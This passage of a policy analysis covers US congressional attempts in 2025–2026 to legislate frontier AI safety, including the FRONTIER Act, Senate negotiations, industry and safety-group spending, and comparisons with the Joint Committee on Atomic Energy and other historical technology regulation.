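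| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Keep a licensed outside organization that continually judges whether the safeguards are good enough |

The spending test is meant to catch laboratories that spend heavily but sell little. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the test and the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which was cut from fifteen days to 72 hours. But a company must pass both tests to move up a tier, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest one.

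The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The secretary of commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model if the secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewals would require a new finding. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. An outside organization that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

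The bill goes well beyond the state laws on the tests of strong governance. It is binding, its fines grow daily, and state attorneys general could help collect them. As a statute, it would be hard to repeal. It covers the hazards that worry experts most, including help with biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

It has some weaknesses, though. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could be allowed even if it were quite dangerous. The secretary, a presidential appointee, would be the only federal official able to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, and a secretary who thought the danger imaginary would never do so. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but, according to the summary, not lower it. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computation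 would therefore escape the law, as the twenty-kilogram printers did in the hypothetical DNA law.

The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk reports, audits or incident reporting, but they could still regulate how businesses used AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Capitol Releases noted that the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

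### September 2026

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the products their companies were building might threaten humanity's existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists the cooperation that followed. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Members of both parties founded a caucus to support small AI businesses and work on federal rules.

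The three safety bills named three different regulators. Trahan defended the choice of Commerce by arguing that the public could see its work, whereas the national security agencies would hide it. The atomic energy program partly supports her argument, since secrecy kept most of Congress from learning about its problems. But the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, knows far more about dangerous technology than Commerce does.

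In September 2026, senators seemed close to a deal on AI safety. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the negotiators' draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

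On the same day, Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both men's remarks and also found Republicans who disagreed. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Hawley still wanted mandatory testing.

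Trump had been less dismissive in June, when he signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. A few days later he talked about giving the public a share in AI companies. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was drafting a bill based on the same idea, under which the government would take half of each major firm. Trump seems to have been open to a government stake in the industry, but not to rules that might slow it down.

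By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the Democrat he was negotiating with, said no committee would act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and published her own framework in the following weeks.

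The House did no better. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). As the Senate began its last week before the election, the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

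Another draft bill leaked in October, this one written by Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### A new majority and an argument about committees

According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the main subject of the midterm campaign, but the result gave Democrats control over which bills reach the floor in both chambers, starting in January 2027.

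They began arguing about the next step before then. On November 19, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan were also revising the FRONTIER Act that month.

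*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, another November proposal, borrows openly from the regulation of older technologies. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities and health officials do with laboratories that handle germs, and each level would have its own required safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Basing a model's level on what it could do, rather than on how much computation went into it, would avoid a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, but abilities are harder to measure reliably than computation.

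Senator Hickenlooper sent a letter about AI safety to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the candidates to lead the new Senate majority, on the same day the SAFE AI Act outline came out. He asked them for a plan from the first day and proposed a select committee (a special committee for a single subject) on AI. He also urged them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people in control. Lieu had already privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to House Democratic leaders.

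On November 20, while Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly on AI, the Associated Press reported a senator's proposal for a select committee (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). A select committee could work on AI full time, while the existing committees also handle subjects such as airlines and highways. But it would take attention and perhaps power from their chairs. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, has her own framework and little obvious reason to share the subject. Hickenlooper wrote that the new committee would "complement" the others but didn't say whether it could send bills to the floor. McMahon's special committee on atomic energy mattered in 1945 because it could write legislation.

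Schumer, who hosted the 2023 forums, won on December 1, which put him in charge of settling this. Cruz had said that a committee vote on his bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. By early December, Congress had still not passed a federal safety standard for frontier models. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start the process again.

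### Where the bills stopped

Hardly any of these bills got as far as a party-line vote or a filibuster, so division between the parties probably does not fully explain why they failed.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Republicans | Republican governors and senators, as well as Democrats |
| Great American AI Act draft | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Preemption, which split the Democrats; a rival committee among Republicans |
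| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | House leaders and the election recess; some remaining opposition to preemption |
| Energy Department testing | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Senate leaders, who scheduled no vote |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | House leaders and the election recess |
| Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | No agreement between the negotiators before the election |
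| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Only an outline, published six weeks before the end of the Congress |

The Senate's sixty-vote rule had some influence, because Cruz needed Democrats to pass anything and so had to keep negotiating. But the House has no filibuster, and Speaker Johnson could decline to act on the bills. He shared Trump's opinion of them and had little reason to make Republicans choose between the president and popular safety rules just before an election.

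Trump's opposition was probably the most important factor, although he never had to veto a bill. Republicans who might have voted for a safety bill knew he could punish them in a primary, and Democrats knew he might refuse to sign whatever they negotiated. But he was only partly responsible. Roll Call reported that no bill had a critical mass of support, and preemption had divided Democrats months before his "hoax" post.

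Supporters of federal AI rules offer preemption of state laws to people who would rather have no federal rules, much as supporters of arms control offered extra weapons to its opponents. Preemption is harder to concede than new bombers were, because it takes away some of the protection that the bill's supporters already have.

Democrats may also have been waiting for a majority, as Lee's account would predict. In June Lieu said his commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year". But Lieu was also sponsoring a bill with a Republican, and his commission gave substantive reasons for rejecting the June draft, so the wait for a majority can explain only part of the delay.

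### Money on both sides

People who think the parties are too alike usually point to money. In September, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) accused both parties of refusing to confront the AI industry even though most of their voters wanted them to.

The AI industry spent money in both parties. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, most prominently from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it set up separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. Weigel reports that its plan resembled that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Republicans credited with helping to defeat Democrats in 2024. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for Leading the Future,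 had once advised Schumer and also worked for Fairshake.

The first target was Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. Weigel found that the attack helped Bores at first, because it gave a little-known candidate a powerful enemy to campaign against. In the same month, Democrats did well in state elections after making promises that included having data centers pay more for their electricity. Weigel suggests that the cryptocurrency strategy did not transfer easily because few Americans own cryptocurrency or think much about it, while many are uneasy about AI.

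Safety groups also raised money, but less. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, set up a rival organization called Public First, which hoped to raise $50 million and also had an arm for each party. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. AI companies were therefore paying for both sides, and some of the money for promoting regulation came from a company that would be regulated. Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft bill shows why some safety advocates find that uncomfortable.

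It is very hard to say how many votes any of this changed, because groups often back candidates who were going to win anyway, and a large swing to the Democrats in November 2026 would have hidden most smaller effects. The record in Congress is better evidence of the industry's influence. The industry failed to get the preemption it wanted in July 2025 and again that December, even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the president was on its side, which suggests that it had not captured both parties.

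The complaint that the parties are alike fits the states better. Newsom and Hochul both weakened strict bills from their own party's legislators, and a Californian who disliked the veto was unlikely to get a tougher law from the Republicans. The complaint also fits the spring and summer of 2026, when neither party's leaders in Congress had united behind a safety plan. By the end of the year it no longer described Washington well, because Trump was calling the danger a hoax while Hickenlooper was pressing Democratic leaders for a plan to regulate AI.

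Deadlock also hurt companies that wanted a single national rulebook less than it hurt people who wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. The companies did not get their rulebook, but they could keep building while three states asked them mostly for reports. There was still no federal law that let the government stop a dangerous model.

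## What the cases suggest for governing AI

People who want a federal law that could stop a dangerous AI model have to decide how to deal with party politics. Some want to keep the subject out of it, and others would pass what they can before most voters notice the issue. Some want candidates to fight over it, and others think one party should claim it and act when that party has the votes.

### Keeping AI safety to a single cause

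In an online debate among supporters of AI safety, one writer argued that campaigners should fight for the laws and treaties they need but keep quiet about every other political dispute, so that they remain acceptable to both parties. The writer imagined an astronomer who finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. If she warned the public and testified to Congress but also posted constantly about zoning reform, people would soon wonder how real the asteroid was.

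AI safety guardrails have public support across party lines, which is worth protecting. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 91 percent of Americans wanted such guardrails, a share too large to come from one party alone.

Some see American climate policy as a cautionary tale. By their account, climate campaigners began with a message almost anyone could accept. Fossil fuel companies then worked to make the message look left-wing, and activists helped them by also taking up left-wing causes. Republicans who might have supported climate policy came to see it as part of a left-wing agenda they didn't want.

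Others in the debate doubted that climate change proved any of this. They pointed out that the main parties in most countries accept climate policy, and thought practical problems had held it back more than polarization had. Another argued that polarization did limited damage because clean energy became cheap. American emissions did fall after 2005 without a strict national limit, mainly because gas, and later wind and solar power, undercut coal.

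That last argument is the most relevant to AI. If making a powerful model safe adds 1 percent to its cost, companies may do it with little outside pressure. If it means giving up their most profitable models, a law will probably have to force them, and passing one in the United States takes votes from both parties. One participant said that polarization at least puts half the country on your side. But in the new Senate, a party-line vote would yield 56 votes, four short of the 60 needed to end debate.

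The campaigners are right to fear polarization in the United States, but staying on topic may not prevent it, because they can't control who else takes up their cause. Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that Republicans reacted against what Democratic politicians said about the climate itself. Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, and he would have done so even if campaigners had said nothing about zoning.

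Campaigners who stay neutral also lose allies. Unions worry about AI and jobs, and parents worry about AI and children. If campaigners refuse to discuss either subject, these groups may write the bill without them.

### Acting before the issue becomes famous

Some people in the same debate expected AI to become a party issue by about 2028 whatever campaigners did, because voters would care so much about it. They wanted to delay that attention and pass bills quietly in the meantime. Supporters of this "Secret Congress" strategy can cite the cut in hydrofluorocarbons and the ADVANCE Act on nuclear licensing.

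In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to making AI policy out of public view. In June 2023 they urged Schumer to hold his AI meetings in the open. They argue that his closed forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and left no full public record. Bills on deceptive election material and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving negotiations, but Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because the press and public had little idea what the bills would do.

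Schumer's forums are a poor test of quiet lawmaking because they were closed but well known, with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on the guest list. Openness did not guarantee success either. Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Sam Altman at a public hearing in May 2023, but the Senate never voted on their licensing plan. Hickok and Rotenberg are more persuasive about access. Outsiders cannot correct what executives tell senators if they cannot hear it, and the atomic energy program suffered from this problem for years.

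Working through insiders has also made people suspicious. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how AI safety developed close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use quantitative reasoning to do as much good as possible. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley thought effective altruists were nearly as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil".

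The most important AI bills can no longer pass unnoticed. In an NBC News exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Companies would in any case notice a bill that let the government halt their models. Smaller measures that nobody has much reason to fight could still pass quietly. Van Hollen, for example, wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

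### Asking candidates to compete

In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier called on candidates to do the opposite. They saw an opportunity for candidates "of either political party" to run against the harms of AI. They argued that Trump's order against state AI laws had put him on the side of wealthy companies and against the populist voters who had elected him. Local campaigns against data centers were already bringing progressives and Trump supporters together.

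The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the case that best supports them, because competition between Nixon and Muskie made it stricter than Nixon wanted. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made a related point to Transformer, saying that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the law. AI safety campaigners had not turned up in large numbers. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew a couple of hundred people at most.

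By November, politicians had good reason to compete for these voters. Hickok and Rotenberg report that 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and that voters favored restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. The exit poll question covered AI and data centers together, so the 56 percent includes people who were mostly angry about their electricity bills. This may explain why so many voters called the subject important even though AI was rarely the main theme of a campaign.

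Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would try to satisfy everyone and drop the risk of human extinction. The ballot measures give his fear some support. A county that bans data centers can protect its water supply and power grid, but an AI company can train the same model in another county. Sanders and Schneier's list of harms includes lost jobs, risky investment and the power of large technology companies, but not biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

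Transformer replies that people in a 2025 poll already ranked extinction last among their worries about AI, so the issue may get into a law only as part of a coalition. The warnings from inside the companies in September 2026 have probably made that ranking outdated. The public also does not have to choose a law's targets. In 1970 angry voters made a clean air law very hard to stop, while Muskie's subcommittee worked out in private what the law should control.

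Competition over AI faces two other difficulties. The first is that Trump cannot run again, whereas Nixon signed the Clean Air Act partly because he wanted to be reelected. Eisenhower could not run again either, and he had little to gain by promising more missiles. Pressure from voters is more likely to influence the Republicans who want to succeed Trump. The second difficulty is that those candidates could also compete in the opposite direction, by promising to build AI faster than China, as Kennedy promised more missiles in 1960.

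### Relying on one party

Democrats could instead try to make AI safety their own issue. The letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office called the time before the next presidential election a "two-year audition" for the new majority. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) also found Democrats arguing that AI's rapid growth required action. Some had already gone much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a plan by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

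In the online debate, some people thought AI safety campaigners should have joined the left years ago, since the left already distrusted the AI companies. Others answered that many people on the left think AI is a scam and would be odd partners for anyone who thinks it might kill everyone. They also pointed out that some Republicans, such as Hawley and Blackburn, had been willing to listen.

A party acting alone doesn't have to weaken a bill to please its opponents. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act this way in 2022, and Germany's Social Democrats and Greens did the same with the first nuclear phase-out. But Republicans ended many of the act's subsidies within three years, and German conservatives loosened the phase-out after eight years.

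The greater problem with waiting for one party is the delay. Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Even if Democrats then held the presidency and both chambers, they would need sixty senators or an end to the filibuster to pass a strict AI law. If they ended the filibuster, a later Republican majority could repeal the law with 51 Senate votes. Democrats might not write a strict law anyway, as Democratic governors showed in California and New York.

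Over the next two years, the majority can still use its committees to subpoena companies and question executives under oath, which doesn't require the president's signature. The committees can also draft a bill detailed enough that its supporters would be embarrassed to weaken it later.

### An atomic committee for AI?

Congress also has to decide who would write such a bill. Several Democrats want a special committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed one in September, almost two months before Hickenlooper's proposal (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate while he was running against Schumer. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group worried about AI systems that do AI research, also proposed a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

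The most powerful joint committee Congress has ever had was the one on atomic energy, so its record is worth comparing with these plans.

| Feature | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Effect | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Exclusive, except for spending | Quick decisions, but no rival committee to object | Van Hollen and Hickenlooper would keep existing committees involved |
| Power to legislate | Could send the same bill to both chambers | Great influence over the law | Van Hollen's would develop bills; Hickenlooper left its powers open |
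| Party balance | No more than five of the nine members from each chamber in one party | Cooperation, but few sceptics | Luján and Van Hollen want both parties represented |
| Access to secrets | A legal right to know what the agency was doing | Early influence, but a monopoly on information | Would need companies' secrets as well as the government's |
| Closeness to industry | Members shared the goal of building reactors | Weak attention to safety | Unsettled; companies hold much of the expertise |

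The committee was strong because it could send bills to the floor and had a legal right to information. These powers did not make it favor the industry, since a committee of sceptics could have used them to slow reactors down.

The party balance guaranteed that both parties took part, but leaders of both parties appointed people who wanted more reactors. By custom, some members always came from the armed services and foreign relations committees, and leaders also balanced the regions, but no custom reserved seats for people who doubted the program. An AI committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could have the same weakness if every member represented a district with a large AI company.

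Access to secrets helped the committee until that access became a monopoly. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 1954 Congress let the committee classify information it had produced, which helped it keep that information from other committees. Members of Congress outside the committee then had to trust it. Anderson's 1957 reforms, which made the experts' safety reports public, are a better model. An AI committee could have a legal right to see companies' test results and a duty to publish whatever would not help an attacker.

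Capture came mostly from the closeness of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to the people it oversaw. Green and Rosenthal, writing in 1961, thought the committee's "positive sense of mission" set it apart even more than its unusual structure did. The law let it use the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff and facilities. The influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of nuclear submarines, over the committee disturbed Stuart Symington. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that the committee and the commission had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what. When a committee helps make a decision, it will find it awkward to investigate that decision later.

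Congress could not easily give one committee exclusive jurisdiction over AI. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports Van Hollen's view that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. In 1946, by contrast, atomic energy was mostly the business of one agency, and few members of Congress outside the committee knew much about it. The Congressional Research Service suggested a compromise for intelligence that might suit AI better, a joint committee filled with key members of the committees already responsible. Chairs who would otherwise resist losing the subject would have seats, but members would also have other work, so the committee might build expertise more slowly.

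Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government, like those Congress set up after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. A commission can hold hearings and build agreement without threatening any committee chair's jurisdiction, but it cannot send a bill to the floor. The 9/11 Commission persuaded Congress to reorganize the intelligence agencies but not to create a joint committee.

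### How far the cases carry over

All this advice rests on about half a dozen cases, and most of the bipartisan laws among them come from a different party system. When Congress created the atomic energy committee, approved the test ban treaty and passed the Clean Air Act, both parties contained liberals and conservatives, and Republicans seldom expected to control Congress. The ADVANCE Act shows that large majorities of both parties can still agree about a dangerous technology, but that law made nuclear licensing easier.

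Researchers have drawn many other lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. None of the four is party politics, although some of the works list domestic political maneuvering among the reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

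Critics of the analogy stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that AI has many more uses than a bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the comparison can still give researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between armed states, help them identify arrangements that are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and a treaty that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason.

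This is a sensible defense, but the review cannot show how often such lessons are right. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, so their authors had already decided it was relevant. All forty-three papers also draw on that same history, so they provide evidence from only one case.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, avoids this problem by comparing four technologies. The table gives three of the characteristics Vermeer considered most relevant to governing them.

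| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that no single technology is a perfect match for AI and that the right model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style controls suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track. Training the largest models fits that description fairly well, because it takes huge numbers of specialized chips. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, as with encryption software, which the American government tried and failed to keep from spreading. A strict licensing law for training could therefore miss much of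 the hazard if it did not also cover the publication of weights.

Genetic engineering is the most hopeful of the four examples, because scientists acted without waiting for political parties. In the early 1970s they paused some experiments they feared might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on how to resume safely. According to Vermeer, academic and industrial laboratories all observed the pause. Such restraint is harder to sustain among a few companies with billions of dollars at stake. It also failed in biology in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, against his country's rules.

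Deadlock between the parties affects AI differently from how it would have affected atomic energy. The American government owned the nuclear materials from 1946, and companies could not build reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. If the parties had deadlocked then, there would have been no private reactors. Private companies already build advanced AI without permission from Congress, so a deadlock leaves them free to continue, and the veto points that would have held back private reactors can now block restrictions on AI developers.

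In 1957 Clinton Anderson got his safety reforms by attaching them to an insurance bill that the nuclear industry badly wanted. AI companies need less from Congress, so they have less reason to bargain. But many of them want a single national law in place of state rules, and legislators can demand strict safety requirements in exchange.
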